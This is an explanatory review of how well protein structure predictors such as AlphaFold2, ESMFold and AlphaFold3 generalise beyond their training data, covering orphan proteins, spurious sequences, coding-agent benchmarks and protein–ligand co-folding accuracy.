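Wang, Lu and colleagues kept 62 designed proteins, all released after 1 May 2020, the training cutoff for SimpleFold and ESMFold. AlphaFold2's cutoff is two years earlier, so none of the three networks can have trained on these proteins' experimental structures.

They describe no such filter for the 77 orphans. AlphaFold2 had trained on nearly all 196 orphans in the 2021 set, so it had probably trained on many of the 77 as well. ESMFold and SimpleFold have later training cutoffs and may have trained on even more of them. The orphan scores in the table are therefore better treated as upper estimates of how well these networks predict orphans outside their training data.

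Even a strict date filter on the PDB can't guarantee that test proteins are new to SimpleFold, because its largest version also trained on about 8.9 million structures predicted by other networks. If these included a test protein or a close relative, the model may have learned the structure that AlphaFold2 or ESMFold predicted, right or wrong, before any laboratory had released an experimental one.

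Test sets also go out of date. AlphaFold3 and ESMFold2 both have training-data cutoffs in September 2021. A designed protein released in early 2021 is a fair test for the three networks in the table, but it may have been in the training data for either of these newer models.

### Why designed proteins are easier

Designed proteins usually have no homologs either, yet networks predict their structures well. Wang, Peng and Yang report that trRosettaX-Single, given one sequence per protein, reached a mean TM-score of 0.79 on designed proteins. A lack of relatives therefore cannot fully explain the poor results on orphans.

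A protein designer typically starts with a target shape and searches for a sequence that strongly favours it. The resulting structure tends to be regular, with straight helices, short loops and a tightly packed core. Much of this can be inferred from a single sequence. For example, a helix makes a full turn every 3.6 residues, so water-repelling residues that recur every three or four positions line up along one side of it, and that side probably faces the core. If AlphaFold2 needs an alignment mainly to find a protein's rough shape, a well-designed protein's sequence may contain enough information to find it without one.

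Natural proteins are often less regular than designed ones. Evolution selects for function, which may require a flexible loop, a cleft with awkwardly placed charges or a fold that is only just stable. These features weaken the link between local sequence and overall shape.

The folds of designed proteins are also often familiar. *Unexplored regions of the protein sequence-structure*, a preprint on sequences generated by protein language models, found that sequences far from any natural one still map to a limited sample of natural structures, built from more than 350 common elements. A protein can thus have a completely new sequence but a fold that is common in the PDB. Such a protein is much less unfamiliar to a network trained on the PDB than one with a new fold.

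Selection makes designed proteins even easier to predict. Laboratories rarely publish structures of designs that failed to fold, so the designs in the PDB are mostly successes. Many designers now run a structure predictor on their candidates and discard those whose predicted shape differs from the intended one. A benchmark made of the remaining designs will favour the predictor used for screening, and probably similar ones too. Even older designs may suit some predictors better than others. Chowdhury and colleagues expected two networks, RoseTTAFold and trRosetta, to do well on their 35 designed proteins because the proteins had been designed with Rosetta, a physics-based program.

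AlphaFold2 did best on average on the 35 designed proteins. It was more accurate than RGN2 on both measures for 49% of them and less accurate on both for 17%, roughly the reverse of the result on natural orphans. A user who chose between the two networks based on the designed proteins would therefore have picked the less accurate one for natural orphans.

Some natural orphans emerged recently from non-coding DNA. Neither design nor long evolution has refined their structures, and some may not have a stable fold. According to *Assessing structure and disorder prediction tools for de novo emerged proteins*, biologists had determined the structures of only four of them by 2023. That is far too few for a benchmark, so most of what is known about predictions for this group comes from surveys of proteins with no measured structure.

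### Coding agents with and without databases

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., December 2026) measures how well protein structures can be predicted from relatives and general knowledge, without a structure-prediction network. It tested 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are general-purpose AI systems that write and run programs to complete a task. The agents received the sequences of CASP16 targets and had a fixed amount of time to predict the position of every atom. They could not use other neural networks, so they could not simply run AlphaFold3. They could search databases of sequences and structures in the open-book condition but not in the closed-book condition.

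The best agent, Fable 5.2, had a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 with the databases and 24.1 without them. The targets could be solved, since Yuan and colleagues found that at least one CASP16 entrant got each fold right. With the databases, agents scored nearly as well as AlphaFold3 on targets with a close template. On targets where the template search found nothing, their mean score was less than half of AlphaFold3's.

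This suggests that the dependence on relatives extends beyond AlphaFold's design, since agents that work quite differently also do well when they can copy from a relative and poorly when they cannot. The comparison also shows that AlphaFold3 does more than copy, because the agents fell far behind it without a template even though they too had access to sequence databases. The rest of AlphaFold3's accuracy must come either from extracting more from the alignment or from what it learned in training, and the benchmark does not separate the two.

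Agents could not make up for this by trying again and keeping the better model, because they had no reliable way to tell which model was better. Zheng and colleagues tested whether energy scores from Rosetta and a traditional force field (a set of equations for the energy of an arrangement of atoms) could identify the better of two attempts by the same agent in one session. The scores barely outperformed random guessing.

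Zheng and colleagues conclude that people have greatly underestimated coding agents at protein folding. That seems reasonable for proteins with a close template, but the closed-book score barely supports it. The CASP16 targets also date from 2024, so the test is no longer blind. The training data may have included descriptions of some of these proteins, in which case 24.1 overstates how well the agents could do on new ones.

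### Building a fair test set

Jumper and colleagues built a test set for the AlphaFold2 paper from a February 2021 copy of the PDB, keeping only structures released after the training cutoff. They removed duplicates, structures with ambiguous or unknown residues, and all structures solved by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a method that works on proteins in solution. They then grouped the remaining chains at 40% sequence identity and kept the highest-resolution chain from each group. Finally, they dropped chains with fewer than 80 resolved residues or more than 1,400 residues in total.

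They then searched for older relatives of each chain in the PDB, and recorded for every position the highest sequence identity of any match that covered it. Different analyses in the paper use different limits on these matches:

| Rule | Chains left |
|---|---|
| Date filter and clean-up only | 10,795 |
| Sequence filter: no older match above 40% identity over more than 1% of the chain | 3,144 |
| Alternative sequence filter: older matches at 30% identity cover at most 30% of the chain | 2,261 |
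| Structural filter: no older structure with a similar fold | No count in these sets |

The date filter does not remove chains related to older proteins. At least 6,743 of the 10,795 chains (62%) have older templates for more than 60% of their length, so a network tested on the full set would mostly be predicting variations on proteins it had trained on. The filter also does not account for a language model's training sequences or for predicted structures.

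With a 40% identity cutoff, the sequence filter removes 71% of the chains. AlphaFold2 still did well on the remaining 3,144. Half had a backbone RMSD below 1.46 Å, excluding the worst-fitting 5% of residues. But a protein that passes the filter can easily have the same fold as a training protein, even if the two are only 25% identical. The filter can also remove useful tests, such as the shortened myoglobin.

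A structural filter would catch distant relatives with the same fold. It would compare each new experimental structure with every structure from before the cutoff and discard the new one if, for example, any TM-score exceeded 0.5. The sets above do not use such a filter, although Jumper and colleagues checked separately that AlphaFold2's accuracy extends to new folds. The filter would probably remove a large share of the 2,261 chains.

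Comparing whole folds still misses smaller similarities. If networks store pairs of short motifs, as the experiments on ESM-2 suggest, a protein with a new fold may consist largely of familiar pairs. The cutoff is also a choice, and TM-scores behave differently for short chains. A set of proteins unlike anything in the PDB may contain a disproportionate number of unusual or poorly measured structures, so low accuracy on it could have causes other than unfamiliarity. None of the three filters checks whether a ligand binds in a familiar way, which matters for the benchmarks on drug-like molecules.

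Another approach is to control the training data as well as the test data. In *NanoFold*, Hayduk and Ramesh built a small benchmark in which everyone trains AlphaFold-style networks on the same fixed set of proteins. Differences in accuracy then come from the design of the network or its training rather than from extra data. They chose a representative set of proteins to counter structural biases in the public data, so it is unlikely to contain many orphans.

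A test on orphans needs a further filter that checks sequence databases instead of the PDB, because all 2,261 chains could pass the rules above and still have thousands of relatives with known sequences. Which proteins pass this filter depends on the databases used and how thorough the search is. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues searched two large databases for homologs of the proteins in their orphan and designed sets, they found a few homologs for some of the proteins, and RoseTTAFold scored better than it had in earlier tests without homologs.

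The clean-up rules can exclude proteins that such a test needs. One of the orphans in the 2021 set, 2KJF, has 60 residues, so the AlphaFold2 paper's minimum of 80 would exclude it. The rule against NMR structures probably removes others, because laboratories often use NMR for small proteins. The left end of the AlphaFold2 depth curve therefore covers longer proteins with few relatives, while the orphan benchmarks include many short ones.

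## Orphan proteins whose structures are unknown

The orphans in the benchmarks are unusual because they all have measured structures. Seçkin and colleagues report that orphans make up 5% to 30% of the proteins in eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi), and laboratories have solved the structures of only a tiny fraction. For the rest, researchers have to judge predictions by comparing them with one another and with indirect evidence.

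### How orphans arise

An orphan may be a heavily changed member of an old protein family or a newly emerged protein. DNA that does not code for protein usually contains stop signals that would end a protein early. If mutations remove these signals, the cell may begin to make a new protein. Biologists can recognise a newly emerged protein by finding the corresponding non-coding DNA in a related species, often between the same two neighbouring genes.

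The origin of most of the worm proteins is unclear. Seçkin and colleagues estimate that 50% to 80% of orphan proteins in general diverged from older families, so many of these worm proteins may have too.

An orphan protein's origin matters for prediction because one that diverged from an older family probably keeps much of that family's fold, while a newly emerged one may have no stable shape. Studies disagree on whether new proteins lack a stable shape more often than old ones.

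### Predictions for the root-knot nematodes

The 48,681 worm proteins form 8,974 groups of homologs, averaging about five proteins each. Seçkin and colleagues aligned each group and used AlphaFold2 to predict the structure of one representative. AlphaFold2's accuracy drops when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and most of these alignments have far fewer. They also ran ESMFold and OmegaFold on single sequences. For comparison, they ran all three networks on worm proteins with homologs in at least four species outside the genus.

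The typical pLDDT of the orphans was below 70 with every network, and lowest with ESMFold. The other worm proteins scored significantly higher, though their typical scores were only around 70. Orphans tend to be short, so Seçkin and colleagues repeated the comparison with non-orphans of similar length and got the same result. Diverged and newly emerged orphans both scored poorly, although the diverged ones should have been easier if the networks could recognise an old fold from a heavily changed sequence.

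The low scores might mean only that pLDDT does not work on such unfamiliar proteins. To check this, Seçkin and colleagues compared the three networks' models of each protein. The models tended to be similar where pLDDT was high and to have different folds where it was low. Low scores are therefore informative, because if a protein has one stable shape, at most one of several conflicting models can be right.

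Agreement is much weaker evidence that a model is correct. All three networks were trained on the PDB, so they may share errors and provide less redundancy than three independent methods would. They also agreed on the shortened myoglobin, and all three were probably wrong.

The networks agreed better on secondary structure. Seçkin and colleagues compared AlphaFold2 and ESMFold with ProtT5, a language model used to predict helices and strands directly from the sequence. Any two of the three methods made the same prediction (helix, strand or neither) for 65% to 75% of residues in orphans, compared with 85% to 90% in other worm proteins. Even the pair that agreed least agreed more often than expected by chance on 95% of the sequences. This fits the finding that ESM-2 relies on short motifs, since secondary structure depends more on nearby residues than the fold does.

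### Failed predictions and disordered proteins

A low pLDDT may mean that the protein has a stable shape the network failed to find. It may also mean that the protein is intrinsically disordered, with no single stable shape, in which case a low score is appropriate. Either could make the networks disagree, so comparing their predicted structures cannot show which explanation is right.

Seçkin and colleagues tried to separate them with three programs that predict disorder from sequence. They chose programs that vary in how closely they are related to the structure predictors, and added a fourth estimate based on how exposed the residues are in ESMFold's models.

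| Method | Relation to the structure predictors | Are orphans more disordered than other worm proteins? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of residues | Calculated from ESMFold's models | Yes |
| LoRA-DR | Uses a protein language model | Yes |
| AIUPred | Similar type of network, unrelated training data | No significant difference |
| flDPnn | Different type of network, unrelated training data | No significant difference |

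If orphans were more disordered, AIUPred and flDPnn should have detected it too. Seçkin and colleagues conclude that disorder alone cannot explain the low scores, and that the structure-prediction networks fail on many proteins that do fold.

Their argument requires AIUPred and flDPnn to be reliable on orphans, but there is some reason to doubt that flDPnn is. *Assessing structure and disorder prediction tools for de novo emerged proteins* tested flDPnn and two versions of another program on proteins whose disorder is known from experiments. Three of these proteins have 67% to 100% of their residues in disordered regions, but the programs predicted 28% to 68%. flDPnn also classed only about 10% of NCYM, a newly emerged human protein, as disordered, although experiments suggest that most of it is. A program that misses so much disorder could also miss a difference between orphans and other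 proteins. However, flDPnn did rank four newly emerged proteins correctly from least to most disordered.

Another result from Seçkin and colleagues suggests that disorder does explain some of the low scores. They checked whether ESMFold and OmegaFold predict similar structures for proteins in the same group, since close relatives normally share a fold. In half of the groups, the median TM-score between predicted structures was below 0.5. Among the groups with inconsistent predictions, those with more disordered residues tended to have predictions that agreed less. The researchers take this as a sign that the proteins move between many shapes, rather than that relatives have different folds.

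The strongest sign of failure is that a search of the PDB with ESMFold's models gave only 133 statistically significant matches. Even if every match belonged to a different group, that would be about 1.5% of the 8,974 groups. At least 20% or so of the proteins seem to have diverged from older families, and if ESMFold had modelled these correctly, many of the models should resemble known structures from those families. Unless most of these proteins have lost their ancestral folds, or their families have no solved structures, ESMFold must have got many of them wrong. The result may not apply equally to AlphaFold2, whose models Seçkin and colleagues did not use in this search.

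### Comparisons with laboratory evidence

Some orphans have experimental structures, although Seçkin and colleagues write that none do. Their claim is true of the worm proteins they studied. In *Do “Newly Born” orphan proteins resemble “Never Born” proteins?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found crystal structures of three bacterial proteins that biologists had described as orphans. A new search found no relatives for one, HI1480, and many relatives within the same genus for the other two. The table gives each model's RMSD from the crystal structure, with its pLDDT in brackets. RoseTTAFold is another network that uses alignments, and its pLDDT scores are converted from a different error estimate.

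| Protein | Relatives | Fold | RoseTTAFold | ESMFold | AlphaFold2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cthe_2751 | Many | Known | Close match (88) | Close match (93) | Close match (98) |
| TM0875 | Many | New | 1.4 Å (68) | 17.7 Å (34) | 1.6 Å (73) |
| HI1480 | None found | New | 1.3 Å (68) | 17.6 Å (39) | 7.3 Å (45) |

All three networks agreed closely with the crystal structure only for Cthe_2751, which has relatives and a known fold. The result for TM0875 suggests that AlphaFold2 can predict a new fold accurately when the protein has relatives.

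HI1480 is the most direct evidence of what a low score means. The protein folds stably enough to crystallise, so its low scores from ESMFold and AlphaFold2 reflect failed predictions rather than disorder. Both networks failed even though the structure had been in the PDB for years and they had probably trained on it. RoseTTAFold's success is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues turned off templates for AlphaFold2 but ran RoseTTAFold with its server's default settings, so it may have used the protein's own crystal structure as a template.

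A single protein cannot show how often low scores on orphans are failures. For newly emerged proteins the evidence is even thinner, because experiments had given only a rough picture of four of them by 2023. *Assessing structure and disorder prediction tools* reports these average pLDDT scores for the four:

| Protein | Experimental evidence | AlphaFold2 | OmegaFold | ESMFold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
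| AFGP, an antifreeze protein in polar cod | Mostly disordered | 31 | 63 | 24 |
| NCYM, from humans | Mostly disordered, with some helices | 41 | 30 | 30 |
| Goddard, from fruit flies | One long helix with disordered ends | 59 | 61 | 49 |
| Bsc4, from baker's yeast | Compact, with many strands | 32 | 35 | 34 |

AlphaFold2 gave almost the same score to Bsc4, the most ordered of the four proteins, and AFGP, the most disordered. The networks did best on Goddard. They all placed its long helix correctly, as one would expect if they can predict local structure without related sequences.

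Bsc4 is also hard to classify as either a failed prediction or a disordered protein. Experiments suggest that it is a molten globule, a compact state with secondary structure but no tight, fixed packing. A low score may be reasonable for such a protein because it has no exact coordinates to predict, but it would be wrong to conclude from the score that Bsc4 is unfolded.

Liu and colleagues also ran the three networks on ten proteins with random sequences that another laboratory had made. That laboratory had measured the proteins' secondary structure and found that four have a substantial amount and six are disordered. Each network predicted more compact shapes for the structured proteins than for the disordered ones, and the difference was statistically significant.

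The confidence scores did not show the same pattern. Structured proteins should score higher than disordered ones, but AlphaFold2's pLDDT averaged 44 for the four structured proteins and 56 for the six disordered ones, and its highest score, 73, was for a disordered protein. ESMFold's averages were also reversed, at 34 and 42. The overall shape of a poor model may therefore be a better sign of disorder than its pLDDT, although ten proteins are too few to establish a rule.

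Liu and colleagues also modelled three natural proteins known to be disordered, and several of the models contained long helices that laboratory measurements do not support. Some of the secondary structure predicted in the worm survey may likewise not exist, which weakens the evidence from the networks predicting about as much of it in orphans as in other proteins.

### Sequences that should not fold

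Most entries in protein databases come from software that searches DNA for genes, and this software sometimes mistakenly picks out a stretch that no cell turns into protein. Biologists call the resulting sequences spurious and would not normally expect them to fold into compact, well-ordered shapes.

In *Folding the unfoldable*, Monzon, Haft and Bateman (2022) ran AlphaFold2 on one sequence from each of 250 spurious protein families. They are a useful control because many of the sequences have similar entries in the databases, so AlphaFold2 can build an alignment even though the protein does not exist. Of the 131 sequences shorter than 100 residues, 17 had an average pLDDT above 70, and six of those reached at least 80. All six models were single helices. Random sequences also scored higher when they were short.

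Only one sequence over 100 residues scored above 70, and its family had probably been listed as spurious by mistake. Its relatives occur in many kinds of bacteria, and an earlier experiment had found that the gene is active, so Monzon and colleagues moved the family to a database of real proteins. At this length, a high score therefore suggested that a protein was real.

Orr and Bateman (2026), in *Folding the unfoldable 2*, repeated the test with newer networks. For spurious sequences of up to 50 residues, the average pLDDT was 81 with AlphaFold3, 71 with AlphaFold2 and 56 with ESMFold. The scores clearly separated real from spurious sequences only above 100 residues. This is probably because a short chain has few possible arrangements, so a network can assign high confidence to its local structure whether or not the protein is real. Some of the short spurious sequences might even form the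 predicted helix if synthesized.

These results are a reason for caution with orphans, because many are short. A high score on a 40-residue orphan is little evidence that it is a working protein with a stable fold.

An orphan may also score low because the protein does not exist. Orr and Bateman trained a classifier to recognise spurious proteins from their length and AlphaFold2's confidence scores, and applied it to bacterial proteins in the AlphaFold database. They then checked 1,000 of the automatically annotated proteins it flagged. Other evidence suggested that 205 were spurious, while 98 matched known families and were probably real. They could not classify the remaining 700 or so. Other programs predicted that 405 of these are disordered, and some of the rest may be genuine orphans.

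### Newly emerged genes in fruit flies

An earlier survey, *The origin and structural evolution of de novo genes in Drosophila* (Peng and Zhao, 2024), identified 555 genes in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* that seem to have emerged from non-coding DNA within the last 67 million years or so. It used AlphaFold2's pLDDT scores to estimate whether the proteins fold, and classed 34 as potentially well folded, 297 as partly folded and 224 as not folded. Biological conclusions like this can depend on how low scores are interpreted.

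Peng and Zhao supported their use of pLDDT by showing that AlphaFold2's scores correlate strongly with those of RoseTTAFold and ESMFold. But the networks may do poorly on the same proteins for the same reason. If HI1480 had been in the survey, its score of 45 could have put it in the "not folded" group, even though it has a crystal structure. The count of 224 is therefore better read as the number of proteins that AlphaFold2 could not model with confidence.

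It is also uncertain whether the 34 high-scoring proteins fold as predicted. About half are predicted to have only one or two helices, and AlphaFold2 also predicts such structures for short spurious sequences. Peng and Zhao ran three 200-nanosecond simulations of atomic movement for each of the 19 proteins with more complex folds, and the folds stayed largely intact. This is evidence that the models are not badly strained, but many proteins take far longer than 200 nanoseconds to unfold, so a wrong structure could also stay intact.

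Of these 19 proteins, 16 have predicted folds similar to structures in the PDB, usually with less than 10% sequence identity. New proteins may often adopt folds that had already evolved, and *De Novo Gene Emergence*, a 2025 review, warns that such a resemblance does not rule out a new origin. But a network trained on the PDB might also be biased towards familiar folds when it has little other information. A larger study, *Sequence, Structure, and Functional Space of Drosophila De Novo Proteins* (2024), refined 1,468 AlphaFold2 models with similar simulations because earlier work had found such predictions unreliable. It concluded that some newly emerged proteins can adopt known structures, but that most resemble random sequences more than they resemble older proteins.

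Peng and Zhao acknowledge that their predictions need experimental confirmation. The most informative proteins to measure would be Eig71Ei, Eig71Ej and CG43251, whose predicted folds have no close match in the PDB. Confirming one of these folds would show that AlphaFold2 got it right without copying a known fold.

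## Ligand complexes ranked by similarity to the training data

Many complexes of proteins with drug-like molecules have experimental structures, unlike most orphan proteins. Laboratories have published thousands of these complexes since the networks' training cutoffs, so researchers can measure how accuracy changes as complexes become less like those in the training data.

### What a co-folding model has to predict

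A co-folding model such as AlphaFold3 takes a protein's sequence and a line of text listing a ligand's atoms and bonds, and returns coordinates for all the atoms of both. To do this, it must fold the protein, find the pocket where the ligand binds, and work out the ligand's pose (its position and orientation). Chemists use the pose to decide which parts of a drug candidate to change.

Docking programs have a narrower task because they start from an existing protein structure. They try many poses of the ligand, usually holding the protein rigid, and score each pose by its estimated energy.

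An alignment helps a co-folding model with the protein but provides little information about the ligand, because a drug candidate has no evolutionary history. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) points out that AlphaFold2 could draw on billions of sequences, while co-folding models have no comparable source for ligands. These models learn ligand binding from solved structures, few of which contain drugs. On its page *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, Apheris, a company that runs a data-sharing network for drug firms, puts the number at about 10,600 of the more than 240,000 structures in the PDB.

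### How Runs N' Poses measures similarity

Škrinjar and colleagues built the Runs N' Poses benchmark from PDB entries released between 30 September 2021 and 9 January 2025. They kept only X-ray structures that show every non-hydrogen atom of the ligand and its pocket, and chose one complex from each group with the same ligands and closely related proteins. This left 2,600 complexes with 3,047 ligands. They ran AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 with the same alignments and generated 25 models of each complex with each network. The main comparison covers the 2,311 ligands for which all four networks produced usable output.

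To find out how familiar a complex is, they compared it with complexes from before the cutoff and multiplied two numbers:

similarity = pocket coverage × pose overlap

Pocket coverage is the percentage of residues within 6 Å of the new ligand that line up with residues within 6 Å of the older one. Pose overlap, a score from 0 to 1 called SuCOS, measures how closely the two ligands, in their bound shapes, match in volume and chemical features. Suppose the new ligand has 20 residues around it, 16 of them line up with residues around an older ligand, and the pose overlap is 0.6. Multiplying coverage by overlap gives a similarity of 80 × 0.6 = 48. The new complex's similarity to the training data is the highest value it gets against any older complex.

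The two numbers are multiplied, so a complex counts as familiar only if both its pocket and the ligand's bound shape resemble ones in the training data. But the calculation first lays the two ligands over each other, so a ligand with a familiar shape would still score as familiar if it sat in the pocket the other way round.

A prediction counts as a success if the ligand's RMSD is below 2 Å and its lDDT-PLI is above 0.8. lDDT-PLI is a version of lDDT, scored from 0 to 1, that uses only the distances between the protein and the ligand. Docking studies normally use RMSD alone because they take the protein structure as given, but a co-folding model can get the protein wrong too. In Runs N' Poses, 8.3% of predictions met the RMSD limit but missed the lDDT-PLI limit, generally because the ligand was in the right place in a badly modelled pocket.

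### Accuracy falls on unfamiliar complexes

All four networks succeed more often on complexes that resemble their training data. AlphaFold3 does slightly better than the others, but its accuracy depends on similarity in much the same way. The pattern holds when RMSD alone defines success, in both small and large pockets, and when each cluster of similar complexes contributes only one member. This last check was necessary because the largest cluster contains 171 complexes of the SARS-CoV-2 main protease.

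Some ligands are exceptions. Many kinds of enzymes use the same helper molecules, called cofactors, so the PDB contains them in a wide variety of pockets. The networks do better on cofactors and on relatives of amino acids and nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA), and these ligands account for most of the successes on unfamiliar complexes. When Škrinjar and colleagues removed every ligand with more than 100 close analogues in the training data, accuracy rose more steadily with similarity. They take this as evidence that a shortage of data is one cause of the failures, since few drug-like molecules have structures in more than one or two pockets.

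The networks tend to fail when a ligand takes a new pose in a pocket they have trained on. Even complexes with a similarity of only 30 to 40 have, on average, over 60% sequence identity and over 80% pocket coverage with their closest training complex. The networks usually put the ligand in the right pocket, and for about nine in ten ligands they also model the pocket's general shape well.

Small errors in the pocket still matter, as docking tests on 727 of the simpler complexes showed. Given the experimental protein structure and the pocket's location, a docking program did about equally well at all levels of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes do not seem inherently harder to dock. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave the program AlphaFold3's predicted protein instead, docking accuracy also fell on unfamiliar complexes. They attribute this mostly to the detailed shape of the predicted pockets,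 which a rigid docking program cannot adjust.

The most informative comparison is with a method that models the protein on the most similar training complex, lays the new ligand over the old one and makes small adjustments to remove clashes. This copying method came quite close to AlphaFold3 on familiar complexes, especially when RMSD alone defined success. The comparison somewhat favours copying, because choosing the most similar complex requires knowing the correct answer. Even so, high accuracy on familiar complexes is weak evidence that a network has learned how molecules bind.

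Each network often ranked a worse structure above the best of its 25 predicted structures. This explains only part of the failures, because even the best of the 25 was less accurate for complexes unlike those in the training data.

Boltz-2 was trained on more of the PDB than its predecessor, Boltz-1, but was not discernibly better on complexes unlike its training data. Its training cutoff of 1 June 2023 is 20 months later than that of the other networks, which gave it over 25,000 additional PDB entries. Škrinjar and colleagues tested both versions on complexes released after that date and measured similarity against each network's own training data. The additional entries made more of the test complexes familiar, so Boltz-2 could have appeared to generalise better on an ordinary benchmark, which does not separate complexes by similarity to the training data.

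Most published complexes resemble the training data by this measure. About 75% of the ligands in Runs N' Poses have a similarity above 50, as do 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters, the benchmark that AlphaFold3's developers used. An average over either set therefore mostly reflects performance on familiar complexes, even though every structure in Runs N' Poses postdates the training cutoff.

A smaller study by Morehead, Giri and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein-ligand docking*, supports the trend. They applied a similar measure to 41 PoseBusters complexes released after AlphaFold3's training cutoff. The accuracy of every deep learning method they tested correlated with similarity to older structures, but the accuracy of a conventional docking program did not. They also tested 122 complexes with uncommon types of pocket, released up to 2019. AlphaFold3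 failed to produce an accurate and chemically valid pose for more than 75% of these, although it had probably trained on many of them, as AlphaFold2 had on the orphans in the RGN2 benchmark.

### Hundreds of ligands in one viral pocket

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026), a second large study, found no such dependence. The team used X-ray structures from its own search for drugs against Mac1, part of a SARS-CoV-2 protein. It had unpublished structures of 551 bound ligands, 489 of which were clear enough for a comparison. All the ligands bind in Mac1's active site.

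They ran three co-folding models and a docking program, DOCK3.7, which used one experimental structure of Mac1 with an earlier inhibitor bound:

| Method | Centre of ligand within 2.5 Å | RMSD below 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold3 | 92% | About 70% |
| Chai-1 | 90% | About 70% |
| Boltz-2 | 91% | 53% |
| DOCK3.7 | 80% | 40% |

The low score for Boltz-2 surprised Kim and colleagues, because its later training cutoff could have given it more Mac1 structures to train on. As in Runs N' Poses, more data brought no visible benefit. DOCK3.7 might have done better with another starting structure. A peer reviewer asked for runs with several, but Kim and colleagues replied that a drug project has to choose one and that their choice was reasonable.

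Among the ligands tested, AlphaFold3's error had no meaningful relationship to how closely a ligand resembled the most similar one deposited before the training cutoff. AlphaFold3 placed two ligands to within 1 Å even though both had little in common with any ligand deposited before the cutoff and lacked the purine ring system that many of the others share.

AlphaFold3 did much worse on changes in the protein's shape. Some ligands cause a short piece of Mac1's backbone to flip, which Kim and colleagues call the twisted state, and others occur with an open state in which a loop moves by about 8 Å. AlphaFold3 predicted 4 of the 19 twisted states and none of the 20 open ones. It also predicted the twist for eight ligands that do not cause it. Contacts between neighbouring molecules in the crystal may have helped hold some of these shapes. If so, a network given only one protein and one ligand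 could hardly be expected to predict them.

AlphaFold3 often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks may rely on common patterns of contact, such as those made by purines, which imitate part of the protein's natural binding partner. They call this interpretation "unsettling" in the replies that eLife published with the peer reviews. A network that had learned the physics of binding should have more trouble fitting a ligand into a pocket of the wrong shape. Experiments with mutated binding sites also support their interpretation.

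The study also included three other proteins, for which laboratories had tested hundreds of molecules picked out by docking. These molecules were less similar to known ligands than the Mac1 set was. Each method was scored on the probability that it ranked a random binder above a random non-binder. Boltz-2's predictions of binding strength beat docking on one protein (84% against 79%), lost on another (68% against 77%) and tied on the third at about 71%. The co-folding models' clear advantage on Mac1 did not carry over to these proteins, although the comparison is not quite fair to them because docking had selected most of the molecules.

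### Why the two studies disagree

Kim and colleagues measured how similar the ligands are as chemical formulas, regardless of how they sit in the pocket. One of their two measures, the Tanimoto coefficient, breaks each molecule into small groups of connected atoms and divides the number of groups the two molecules share by the number of distinct groups across both. If each molecule has 40 groups and they share 16, the coefficient is 16/64 = 0.25, about the level expected of two random molecules. The other measure is the percentage of atoms that belong to the largest piece both molecules contain.

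Two ligands with a Tanimoto coefficient of 0.25 can still fill the same pocket in nearly the same way. With pocket coverage of 90% and pose overlap of 0.7, their similarity would be 63 on the Runs N' Poses measure. Škrinjar and colleagues show a real complex of this kind, with a ligand that looks new by its formula but has a close precedent by its pose. AlphaFold3's developers used a formula-based limit in their validation, and this complex would be classified as unfamiliar under such a limit.

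Many of the Mac1 complexes could be familiar in the same sense. Up to 326 of the team's Mac1 ligands were in public databases before the networks' training cutoffs, and nearly all of the 551 new ones belong to four chemical families. The new ligands bind in one pocket and make many of the same contacts. If most of them have a high pose similarity to earlier complexes, a success rate of about 70% is consistent with the results of Runs N' Poses, and the set would contain too few unfamiliar complexes to show a trend. Purines may have made the task even easier, because they resemble parts of nucleotides, which the networks predict relatively well.

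The definition of success may also explain some of the difference. Kim and colleagues used only the ligand's RMSD, so a correct pose could count as a success even if a loop in the pocket was closed when it should be open. Some of these predictions would probably fail the lDDT-PLI condition in Runs N' Poses.

This explanation remains untested because Kim and colleagues did not calculate pose overlap. One of eLife's reviewers said that comparing ligand formulas was critical but not sufficient to show whether the networks had memorised poses. The team then compared its ligands with all those in the PDB, again only by formula, and this satisfied the reviewer. Anyone could now test the explanation, since most of the structures are in the PDB and the team has released its predictions. If the explanation is right, the errors should be concentrated among the complexes with the lowest pose similarity.

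The Mac1 result is a good guide for a drug project that already has dozens of structures of its target and needs poses for variations on the same few molecules, but it provides little evidence about new pockets. Runs N' Poses covers far more proteins, so it is the better guide to how well networks predict ligands that bind in new ways. Its main weakness is that the PDB contains few unfamiliar complexes, and later cutoffs leave even fewer. The similarity scores also depend on automatic alignments, which can miss a similar training complex. A correlation across different complexes also cannot show what a network would have predicted without a particular training structure.

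### Physically impossible poses

A predicted pose can be close to the experimental one and still be impossible. PoseBusters, which is also a benchmark, checks for this automatically. It tests, for example, whether atoms overlap and whether the ligand is still the molecule the user specified.

Unlike accuracy, the pass rate hardly depends on similarity to the training data. Among the successful predictions in Runs N' Poses, 67% passed every check for complexes with a similarity below 50 and 72% for those above 50, a difference within the margin of error. Roughly three in ten accurate poses therefore failed at least one check.

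The most common fault, in 23.4% of all models, was a ligand atom too close to the protein. Another 16% had the wrong chirality, meaning that the atoms around some carbon or similar atom formed the mirror image of the correct arrangement. A mirror-image molecule is a different substance and may bind differently. Some of these errors could have come from the input, because the PDB's text formulas do not always specify the chirality. Others occurred even though the formula was explicit. All four networks gave one such ligand the wrong chirality, and Škrinjar and colleagues suspect that they were reproducing a similar group in the closest training complex.

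Boltz-1x, a modified version of Boltz-1, removes most of these faults by pushing atoms towards physically reasonable positions during diffusion. Its success rate is no higher than Boltz-1's and depends on similarity to the training data in the same way. Passing the checks is therefore not evidence that a network has predicted an unfamiliar complex correctly, and repairing the chemistry may even make a wrong pose harder to notice.

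### Training on company structures

Drug companies keep many structures of protein–ligand complexes secret. Five companies, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda, used theirs to further train OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold3. Each company trained the network on its own computers and shared only the changes to the weights, which Apheris combined into one model. Ewen Callaway reported the results for Nature in September 2026.

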